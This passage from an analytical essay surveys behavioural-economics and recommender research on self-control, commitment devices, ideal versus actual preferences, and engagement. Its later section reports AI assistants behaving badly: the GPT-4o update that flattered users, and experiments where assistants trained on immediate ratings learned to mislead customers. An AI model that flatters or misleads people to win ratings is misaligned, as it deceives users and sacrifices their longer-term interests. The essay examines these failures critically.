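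The experiment tests a theory by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which resisting a temptation has a cost of its own. In their model, the value of a menu is

max(u + v) − max(v)

where u is how good an option is and v is how tempting it is, and each maximum covers everything on the menu. Suppose that doing the task has u = 10 and v = 0, and reading the story has u = 4 and v = 3. The table compares this person with a present-biased person who has the same u but feels no cost of resisting.

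| Menu | Costly self-control | Present-biased, gives in | Present-biased, resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Task or story | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Story only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With both options available, the first person does the task, since 10 is more than 7, but loses 3 by resisting the other option. She therefore ranks the mixed menu strictly between the other two. A present-biased person values the mixed menu by what she expects to choose from it, so she has no reason to avoid it unless she expects to give in.

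A quarter to a third of Toussaert's participants ranked the menus like the first person. When they faced the story anyway, almost all of them resisted it, as they had expected. Someone who watched only their behaviour would see no sign of a conflict. Giving more weight to these people's long-term preferences would change nothing, because they already act on them. Removing the temptation would help. If the woman with the television series always turns it off at eleven but hates doing so, her assistant could stop showing her the next episode's title.

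### Contracts to exercise less

The most serious doubts about using commitment devices as evidence come from an experiment at a gym in the American Midwest. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, recruited 1,248 members. In one set of questions, members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 paid only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment is never larger than the guaranteed one, so the obvious reason to choose it is to make oneself exercise.

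Many members chose the contract. Carrera and colleagues used a model of present bias, described below, to estimate how much worse off it left them.

| Visits required | Share choosing the condition | Estimated average loss to those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 or more | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 or more | 32% | $10.51 |

The 12-visit contract increased visits by 3.51 on average among members who received it at random. But many of those who chose a contract missed their target and would have lost the money. Others put off going at first and then went too often near the end to avoid the penalty.

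Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts to go to the gym less. A member could choose $80 on condition that she made fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits, and between 27% and 34% accepted. This could make sense for someone who uses the gym to put off other work. But members who took a contract to go more were more likely to take the contract to go less with the same threshold. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 13% to 17% would have taken both contracts at the 12-visit threshold, and the positive correlation implies that more than this did. No single view about how often one should exercise explains risking $80 on going at least 12 times and another $80 on going at most 11.

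Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the members' choices. Only 1.8% chose an obviously worse payment when Carrera and colleagues offered one as a test, and 3.5% failed an attention check. The sample was also better at arithmetic than the general population. The researchers ruled out confusion between the two kinds of contract. They also found that members didn't accept only the contracts whose conditions they expected to meet anyway.

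### How noise produces demand

Commitment contracts are hard to value, because a person has to predict her future visits, her future moods and the chance of losing the money. Suppose that a free contract is worth −$5 to everyone, so that nobody should accept it. People misjudge its value, with errors that average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10. A person accepts if her error is greater than $5, which is half a standard deviation. The probability of this is

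P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 0.31

where Z is a standard normal variable. About 31% of people would therefore accept a contract that is bad for all of them. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but they don't cancel out, because a person who undervalues the contract refuses it just as she would have done anyway.

This is slightly more than the 28.4% who opened the savings account in the Philippines, so that figure alone could not show that anyone wanted commitment. The link between opening the account and the clients' answers about time suggests that many of them did not open it by mistake.

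Noise can also explain why the same people take opposite contracts. Suppose both contracts are worth −$5 to everyone, but members misjudge that value, with errors that have a standard deviation of $2 for half of them and $20 for the other half. The first group accepts each contract 0.6% of the time and the second group accepts each 40% of the time. Overall, 20% of members take each contract, but about 40% of those who take one also take its opposite. People who like saying yes, or who believe that anyone offering a contract must have a good reason, would also tend to take both.

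Other studies are open to the same doubt. Of the 33 studies of commitment contracts that Carrera and colleagues list, only 17 mention confusion, social pressure or any similar explanation. Carrera and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Toussaert in which only a third of the participants made choices fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control.

### Putting a price on changed behaviour

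Carrera and colleagues tried to separate noise from a wish for self-control by asking gym members to value payments of $1, $2, $3, $5, $7 and $12 per visit. For each payment, members forecast how often they would go and stated the largest fixed sum they would turn down to get the per-visit payment instead. The rules for choosing which answer would count gave members a reason to state that sum truthfully.

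Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym 12 times if she gets $2 a visit and 13 times if she gets $3. If she had no wish to change her behaviour, the increase would be worth about $12.50 to her. She would earn an extra dollar on each of the 12 visits she already expected to make. She would make the thirteenth visit for $3 but not for $2, so after accounting for the bother of going, it would leave her about 50 cents better off on average. If she says the increase is worth $14.50, the extra $2 is what she would pay to get her future self to the gym once more. Carrera and colleagues call this the behaviour change premium.

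The premium can be negative as well as positive, so random errors cancel out in the average. For the contract worth −$5, people's stated prices would average −$5 if the researcher allowed negative prices, but about $2 if the lowest allowed price were zero. A tendency to say yes also cancels out when the researcher compares two payments, provided that it doesn't grow with the size of the payment.

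On average, members were willing to pay between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit. This is good evidence that gym members want to exercise more than they expect to. But the amount a member would pay was unrelated to whether she took a contract. Some members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This information raised the average amount members would pay but made them less likely to take a contract to exercise more. If taking a contract were a good measure of how much people want help with self-control, the share taking one should have risen too.

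Carrera and colleagues then estimated members' present bias. They put the average β at 0.55, but found that members believed theirs was 0.84. They estimated the delayed benefit of a visit at $9.66, so present bias leads members to undervalue each visit by $4.39. A designer deciding how much weight to add to exercise could therefore use either of two figures. The premium, at most $3.00, reflects what members wanted when they were planning. Adding $4.39 would offset all of their present bias, including the part they don't know about, but a designer who uses that figure has to assume that the bias is an error.

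Either figure could supply a default weight for gym visits, though neither is much help in setting weights for television or savings. The premium is less useful for learning that a particular member differs from the default, because one person's prices are too noisy. Her answers would barely shift the earlier prior unless the assistant could collect many of them.

### Why someone might refuse

Outside experiments, few people buy formal commitment devices. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, lists informal ones, such as joining a gym or making a New Year's resolution, and says that behavioural economists created most of the formal ones. One of these, the website stickK, had 424,000 commitments, which the slides call relatively few. A value-learning system might conclude that hardly anyone cares much whether their long-term preferences prevail.

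But a completely naive planner, who never foresees a lapse, would pay nothing to prevent one, however strongly she wanted to keep to her plan. If the woman with the television series is sure every evening that she will stop after one episode, she will turn down a free screen lock, and her refusal shows only that she doesn't expect to need it.

Partly naive people may also choose a commitment that is too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John describes a field experiment in which low-income people chose their own savings plan and the penalty for failing to follow it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. People more aware of those problems were less likely to sign up and less likely to default.

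The gym members' averages can show how this happens. Suppose that a deposit costs a client 10 now and gives her 11 later. She wants to make it when she plans ahead, but expects that on the day she will value the 11 at only 0.84 × 11 = 9.24 and skip the deposit. She therefore adds a penalty of 1, payable later if she skips it, which she expects to raise the value of depositing to 0.84 × 12 = 10.08. But her real β is 0.55, so on the day the deposit is worth only 0.55 × 12 = 6.6 to her, and she defaults. She would have needed a penalty of about 7.2. A system that measured her meta-preference by the size of her penalty would conclude that it was weak, when she had only underestimated the temptation.

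People who know themselves well may refuse a commitment contract because they want to stay flexible. Suppose a gym visit brings a woman $10 of later benefit, and its immediate cost to her varies daily, with every value from $0 to $12.50 equally likely. On a fifth of days the cost is more than $10 and she is right to stay at home. Her β is 0.8, so when she decides whether to go, she values the later benefit at $8 and goes only if the cost is below that. She knows this about herself.

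| Arrangement | Share of days she goes | Average value per day |
|---|---|---|
| She decides each day | 64% | $3.84 |
| A contract forces her to go every day | 100% | $3.75 |
| She goes whenever the cost is below $10 | 80% | $4.00 |

She has a real meta-preference for going on 80% of days instead of 64%, but she should reject the contract because it is too crude and would make her go even with a fever. Carrera and colleagues show that in a model of this kind, nobody with a perceived β of 0.8 or more would want any commitment contract if costs exceeded benefits at least a fifth of the time. With a β of 0.6, she would accept the contract in this example, because if she decided for herself she would go on only 48% of days and get $3.36. If costs ranged up to $15 instead, she would refuse the contract even with a β of 0.6.

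An assistant could be more precise than a gym contract by learning to tell a fever from reluctance, and encouraging her only on days when she would later agree that she should have gone. Her refusal of a rigid contract is only weak evidence that she would refuse this kind of help. But the assistant would have to recognise which of her changes of mind have good reasons.

### Choosing rules and then breaking them

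Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a more direct method. They paid people in a way that encouraged them to report which rules, all standard axioms of decision theory, they wanted their decisions to follow. One of these, independence, requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Participants then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke the rules they had selected. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out each conflict and let them reconsider, many revised their choices to fit the rules.

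Nielsen and Rehbeck also included control rules. Like the contracts to exercise less, these help show whether people will accept whatever they are offered. According to the paper's online appendix, 60% of participants selected all six axioms and 64.5% selected none of the control rules. The average participant chose about 84% of the axioms and 11% of the control rules. At the gym, 49% took the contract for at least 12 visits, while around 30% took contracts to go less often. People seem to have been considerably more discriminating about decision rules than about exercise contracts, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

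The revision stage is the most useful part for a value learner. A contract shows only that a person sides with her plan before the temptation arrives, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw both the rule and their choice and could change either. Those who changed the choice treated the rule as authoritative, while those who changed the rule or kept both endorsed the rule less strongly than it had seemed. A similar test would help establish whether the man with the bacon wanted to apply the principle that "short-term values are less important" or was just inclined to say it.

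The method may influence the people it studies, a weakness that Professor Long and Paul Kurtz would recognise. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that this method and its main rival both involve some education or "preaching". Explaining an axiom may persuade people to accept it, and pointing out a conflict may suggest that they ought to remove it. The study also notes that some people may break an axiom deliberately and stand by their choice, in which case the axiom may be the wrong standard for them.

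Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules concern risk, not time, but an assistant could adapt the procedure. One afternoon it could ask the woman whether her plan for the evening should override what she wants at eleven o'clock. It could also offer the opposite rule, to check that she doesn't agree to both. After a night when she watched two more episodes, it could show her the rule and the choice together and ask which she would change. The timing of that question would matter a lot, since she might change the rule at midnight but regret the episodes at breakfast.

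## News readers asked what they ideally want to read

Asking someone to compare a rule with what they watched last night takes a conversation, but a recommender could ask the simpler question of how much they would ideally want each item it might show. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one news recommender around this question and another around what people actually want, then compared the results.

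The researchers first ran a training study in which 898 people saw 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers set ten articles aside as possible recommendations. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict each person's actual and ideal ratings of those ten from the "now" and "later" ratings of the other 42.

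In the main study, 6,488 new participants gave "now" and "later" ratings for the 42 posts, but nobody asked them about their ideals. The models predicted which of the ten remaining articles each person would actually want most and which they would ideally want most. Each participant then received one of these two articles or a random one, depending on their group. For these readers, an "ideal preference" was a personalised estimate based on what 898 other people had said, which makes it somewhat like a default.

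### What the ideal recommender changed

Both models picked the same article for roughly four in ten people, so Khambatta and colleagues compared the models on the 2,504 participants for whom the picks differed. Participants could choose the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Everyone then read the recommended article whatever they had chosen, so that the later ratings would not come only from people who wanted it.

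| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off after reading (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
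| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

The last column is an estimate from the reported t-values, assuming groups of equal size. The largest difference, 0.37, means that a randomly chosen reader of an ideal-preference article would feel better off than a randomly chosen reader of an actual-preference one about 60% of the time. Khambatta and colleagues registered eleven predictions before collecting the data, and ten were correct. Contrary to the other prediction, people given actual-preference articles were no more likely to say they would read similar ones in future.

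The training study also gives a rough idea of how much recommending articles by ideal preferences lowers actual ratings. Among participants for whom the models would have picked different articles, the ideal-preference article scored 14.8 points higher on ideal ratings and 4.4 points lower on actual ratings. A system that added the two ratings would therefore favour the ideal-preference article on average unless it gave actual ratings more than 3.3 times as much weight, which leaves a wide margin for setting a default weight. But the researchers had chosen the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed, and a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other.

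A recommender could also give everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating. In the training study, that article's ideal rating averaged 65.1, and personalisation raised this by only 3.2 points, compared with a gain of 6.6 points for actual ratings. Ideal ratings of the most popular article had a standard deviation of 33 points, almost the same as the 34 for actual ratings, so the smaller gain does not show that people's ideals are more alike than their actual preferences. The models were not very good at predicting who would disagree about the article.

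### What "ideally" meant

Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study reported how they felt minutes after reading one article. The researchers did not check whether anyone felt better off a week later, or whether readers would keep using a service that gave them articles they enjoyed less. Participants said they would be slightly more likely to return to the ideal recommender, but had no opportunity to do so.

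The question about ideals doesn't mention time either. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest an article with personal finance tips, while the actual recommender was more likely to suggest one about a paternity scandal, which fits the idea that ideals favour the long term. But Khambatta and colleagues also give the example of a reader who ideally wants even-handed political reporting, which need not benefit her years from now. She may want to be well informed, or feel that she ought to be. After a hard week she might ideally want to read something silly, just as the smoker calmly decided to smoke a cigar at her brother's wedding.

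It is also unclear whether the ratings were meta-preferences. Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold, which would qualify. But they asked how much people would ideally want to read an article. A reader could rate a finance article highly because she wishes she were more interested in finance, or because she would read it if she had more time. Only the first reason involves a preference about her own preferences.

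### Why more reading can be worth less

The readers in this experiment were more likely to choose the articles that left them feeling worse off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how such choices can mislead a platform that sincerely wants to please its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away, though they might have welcomed a refill of salad.

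Their model divides a user into an impulsive system and a deliberate one. After each item, the deliberate system wants to continue with probability q, and otherwise it has had enough. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive system, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Each item has an average value of v to the deliberate system while it is still interested and none afterwards, and it takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. The expected number of items and their net value are

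items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she continues with after she has had enough. Her deliberate system also decides whether she visits the platform, and she stays away if the expected value is negative.

Suppose that each article in a news feed is worth 1.5 to a reader and takes time worth 1.

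| Feed | q | p | Articles read | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the changes increase her reading from five articles to six, but one makes her better off and the other worse off. A platform that measured only the length of her visits could not tell them apart. If it kept making the feed more moreish, her reading would rise until p reached about 0.71, when she would be reading 7.5 articles and gaining nothing from them. Beyond that point she would stop visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

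Reducing moreishness isn't always right, because articles that are hard to stop reading may also be better. If the more moreish feed also raised the value of an article from 1.5 to 1.8, she would get 3.0 from that feed, more than from the original. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when impulse plays no part. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching only because it takes longer than one short video to explain the same thing.

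### Signals that separate impulse from interest

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform ask people how long they want to spend on it. If the reader of the more moreish feed says she wants to read five articles but usually reads six, the extra article implies that p/(1 − p) is 1, so p is 0.5. The platform shouldn't just minimise the gap between what she wants to read and what she reads, since a feed so bad that she never opened it would reduce it to zero.

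If a new design makes people read more per visit but fewer people visit, the site has probably become more moreish. A reader who often leaves when the site suggests a break was probably continuing on impulse, because the break gives the deliberate system a chance to stop. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer being right about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which the viewing data cannot establish.

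A platform could also survey people after their visits, but it should compare satisfaction between versions of the feed instead of between long and short visits to the same one. With the more moreish feed in the table, a reader gets about 2.6 on average from a visit of ten articles and 0.8 from a visit of five, because her longer visits are mostly those in which her interest lasted. A platform that saw this might decide to encourage longer visits, although switching to this feed had reduced her average from 2.5 to 1.5.

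These signals help identify which system is in control, but not which one should be. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate system's preferences as the person's real ones, so they give no weight to anything that pleases only the impulsive system. Khambatta and colleagues' readers enjoyed the actual-preference articles half a point more on a seven-point scale. Whether that enjoyment should count is a normative question, like the one an observer faced about Alice and her doughnut.

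### Welcome and unwelcome changes of taste

Recommenders can also change what people want. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to read the recommended article even after declining it. Among them, those given an ideal-preference article were more inclined to read similar articles in future than those given an actual-preference article, by 0.27 points out of seven. The researchers had not predicted this, so the result is only suggestive. If recommendations can increase people's interest in articles about personal finance, they can presumably do the same for articles about paternity scandals.

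Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to discourage recommenders from changing people's preferences in unwanted ways. They predict the "natural shift", which is how a person's preferences would develop if recommendations were random, and penalise a recommender for departing from it. The penalty depends on how much better the chosen items suit the preferences she develops than the preferences she would have had if recommendations were random. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method will also penalise some harmless recommenders.

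Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that such methods ignore whether the person welcomes the change. Suppose a woman would rate both chess videos and gossip videos at 2 after months of random recommendations, but a recommender has raised both to 8. Each chess or gossip video she watches adds 6 to Carroll and colleagues' penalty. If she had always wished she liked chess and is dismayed by her interest in gossip, the first change is good for her and the second is bad. We can't tell which is which from how her tastes changed or what caused the change.

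A system could not infer from the woman's disapproval of her liking for gossip that she wants to stop liking it. Ashton and Franklin call a liking that one disapproves of a guilty pleasure, and point out that someone may have one without wanting to lose it. They therefore distinguish preferences about one's present tastes from preferences about one's future tastes. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how their tastes change. The woman might be glad if playing chess with a friend led her to enjoy it, but resent a company that secretly caused the same change.

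Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item may affect their preferences and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them, so that someone labelled a lover of 1970s musicals could say whether the description fits. But to ask for consent, the system must be able to predict how an item will change someone, which Carroll and colleagues have tried only in simulation.

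The argument is convincing about what causal evidence leaves out, but less convincing in its claim that meta-preferences can fill the gap. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, because a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. But they concede that a recommender might first change someone's meta-preferences and then, with her approval, her preferences. The woman who met Professor Long or Paul Kurtz would have been easy to manipulate in this way.

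### Ideals that cost nothing

People may also misreport their ideals even when no recommender encourages them to. Many people admire self-denial, so a person can look good by claiming her short-term desires are weak. A pupil who says she would rather revise than play pleases her teacher. Authorities have a reason to encourage this, because someone who disowns her immediate wants is more likely to pursue her other aims by doing as she is told. Misreporting one's preferences because of social pressure is called preference falsification.

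The pupil may have good reasons to revise, and she falsifies nothing by deciding to put her exams first. But if she also denies that she would have enjoyed playing, a system learns that she is giving up very little, when she may be giving up a lot.

If the system also applies a meta-preference for the long term, it discounts the same desire twice. The liking for bacon of the man in the bacon example had a weight of 0.6, which his meta-preference reduced to 0.4 under Armstrong's 2018 rule. If he were ashamed of the liking and reported it as 0.3, the same meta-preference would reduce it to 0.1. He would then get bacon on fewer than one morning a week instead of nearly three.

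This bias could affect Khambatta and colleagues' results as well as their recommender. A participant who thinks she ought to care about her finances may rate the finance article highly as an ideal, and another may, for the same reason, say that it made her better off. The ideal recommender would then appear to succeed even if it helped nobody. Willingness to pay and to use the service again are probably less exposed to this bias, and the benefits on those measures are only about a quarter as large as the benefit on feeling better off. Exaggeration could explain this difference, but so could readers sincerely finding the article useful and rather dull. Answering online may have reduced the pressure to impress others, but people may also exaggerate to think well of themselves.

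A reader gives up nothing by rating an article at 90, and she doesn't even have to read it, whereas people who limit their future phone use give something up to act on an ideal. A recommender could ask for a similar sacrifice by having her choose tomorrow's articles today and showing her only those. But people sometimes accept a costly commitment by mistake, as the gym contracts show.

Asking indirectly may help. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with 18 participants, including representatives of seven large platforms. Several had found significant differences between answers when people were asked whether a post made them angry and when they were asked whether it would make people angry. Researchers use such indirect questions to reduce some biases. A news service could ask a reader what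 people like her would enjoy, which would let her reveal an interest in scandal without saying it is her own. But her answer would then depend partly on her opinion of other people.

### What platforms do with the answers

Large platforms already combine what people say with what they do. Five of the seven at the workshop used surveys about individual items. They can survey only a small fraction of views, so they train models to predict the answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers, which means the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. A ranking system that weighted such predictions heavily would be acting mostly on error.

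Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a video matches their interests and adding the predicted answers to the ranking. Videos with high predictions get a modest boost and those with low predictions move down. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These results look better than those of Khambatta and colleagues, whose ideal recommender lost clicks, but Meta asked about interests, and a video about a scandal can match someone's interests perfectly without being what she would ideally want to watch. The test provides little evidence of what Meta would do if a stated ideal reduced engagement, and Meta reported the results itself.

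A second Meta project found that some survey questions predict users' behavior better than others. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions about a video, with 58,000 to 77,000 answers to each from people in 18 countries. They asked whether the video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their model was right 78% of the time without a survey answer and 83% of the time with the answer about returning. The other two answers made no significant difference.

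Of the three survey questions, the one closest to an endorsement asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, and the answers barely predicted whether the viewer would return. This casts doubt on Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion that return visits reveal the deliberate system's judgement. Habit, which their model leaves out, may be part of the explanation, as it was for phone use. A platform that chose its survey question by how well the answers predicted return visits would have no reason to keep the one about whether the time was worthwhile.

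Bakhshi and colleagues also ran a 14-day test in which they ranked videos using the predicted answers about returning. Visits per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The researchers say these results do not establish any longer-term value to users. An effect measured over two weeks can even be the opposite of the long-term effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook stopped using some measures of content quality to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

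Stated preferences can conflict with those inferred from behaviour. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had arranged for themselves with one that maximised engagement, and found that the participants' feeds resembled it less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants' feeds still contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide, which somewhat eases the worry that people ideally want to hear only from their own side.

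How a platform asks people what they want also affects whether their answers are useful. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group described what they wanted in an interview and another filled in a structured form. The interview group preferred the resulting feed to a standard one 48% of the time and the standard one 29% of the time. For the form group, the figures were 33% and 28%, which is not a significant preference. A platform that tried only the form might wrongly conclude that people's stated preferences were not worth collecting.

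Most people never state what they ideally want to read. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few per cent of users on most platforms adjust what their feeds show them, other than by following accounts. They also cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides how many likes a post has. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, whereas 35% left it on when that was the default. If the two groups were similar, about a third of people would keep whichever setting they were given. An assistant that took this as agreement would mistake its designers' choice for the users' own.

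## Chat assistants trained on ratings given in the moment

Meta had to choose whether the setting that hides likes would start on or off. Chat assistants also favour some of a person's wants over others, but much of that weighting is a by-product of how developers collect feedback. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trace many of the assistants' failures at personal advice to the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare possible answers to a request and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like it. A rater can soon find out whether a piece of code works, but has to judge advice about leaving a job months before anyone knows how the decision turned out.

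### A weight that nobody chose

In the standard version of the method, the developer fits a reward model to the raters' comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The developer then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose an answer is worth s to her while she reads it and l over the following months. If a rater notices all of s but only a share λ of l, the reward model learns to score the answer at s + λl. The numbers below are invented.

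| Answer | s | l | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures her | 6 | −4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Suggests that she ask the other person | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

When λ is 0, raters choose the reassuring answer 95% of the time. The other answer scores higher only if λ is above 0.375. The timing of the ratings determines how much her next few months count, even if nobody at the company has an opinion about how much they should.

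This λ has much the same effect as the β of present bias but a different cause. A rater who cares equally about today and next year will still produce a low λ if she can't tell what an answer will lead to. Hiring raters who are more patient would therefore not solve the problem.

The table also leaves out the effect of repetition. One reassuring answer probably does no harm, so its l may be close to 0. Anderson and colleagues worry that weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship, and that comparing single answers never penalises this. Companies that charge by usage or set targets for keeping users have another reason to prefer answers that keep the conversation pleasant.

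### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

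OpenAI gave a likely cause in a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small shift in such a mixture can have a large effect. If a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9, the frank answer wins as long as the thumbs ratings make up less than 2/7 of the total weight, or about 29%. A developer who raised their share from 20% to 35%, perhaps only to give users more of a say, would make flattery the better strategy.

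Most of OpenAI's checks had the same short horizon as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

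The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did reflect something people wanted. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained about excessive affirmation, and then complained again when ChatGPT became colder. A developer who gave no weight to the pleasure of a warm answer would also misjudge what some users want.

### What people think afterwards

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still agree with their ratings a day or two later. They built a browser extension called BITE, which asks users to rate a conversation after discussing a practical matter such as travel, shopping or homework. If a user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation, BITE asks whether she would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated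 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Mean change (five-point scale) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for testing five ratings (the fifth was harmfulness). For clarity, 29 ratings fell and none rose, which would be overwhelming evidence if the conversations were independent. But the p-value was 0.068, which is what the usual approximation for this test gives when only four people change, all in the same direction. The researchers therefore probably compared averages for each participant, which leaves very little data. The follow-up question also asked for revisions, which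 may have encouraged them.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the averages. One relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and told colleagues about it with complete confidence, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and was disappointed by the meal. Both learned something new about the answer, but what they wanted may not have changed, as with the people who switched snacks once they knew how hungry they were. The participants' later judgements deserve more weight because they were better informed, whether or not long-term preferences are given priority.

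Gebreegziabher and colleagues can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to think one should have seen a result coming. Homework made up 69% of the conversations BITE captured, and two days is too short to show whether the help made anyone a better student.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used later judgements to train assistants. They argue that immediate ratings depend on the rater's forecast of what will follow, and that the assistant can influence this forecast. A shopper who rates advice before buying must guess whether the product will suit her. Suppose that the product's real l, in the notation used earlier, is −4, but the assistant persuades her to expect 2. Her rating of the answer can rise by up to 6 points without any benefit to her. In their experiments, assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead customers in this way.

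Their remedy is to show the rater a simulated outcome before she rates, so that she learns, for example, whether the product she bought has the feature she needed. They tested this in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Assistants trained on these hindsight ratings served customers better than those trained on immediate ratings, including when the customers were human participants. But language models played the customers in most of the training, and a missing feature is easy to recognise once someone points it out. A simulation of how the woman with the ambiguous romance would feel next spring would be much less reliable.

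In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using automated methods that protect users' privacy. They looked for three risks: that a conversation might leave a person with distorted beliefs, lead her to value judgements that are not really her own, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when the topic was relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for such harm.

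We would expect that last finding if ratings track s and largely miss l. But it is only a correlation, and most users never rate a conversation, so those who did may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for harm from transcripts alone, so they could not tell whether a message Claude drafted for a user to send to their partner ended the relationship or saved it.

### Goals against temptations

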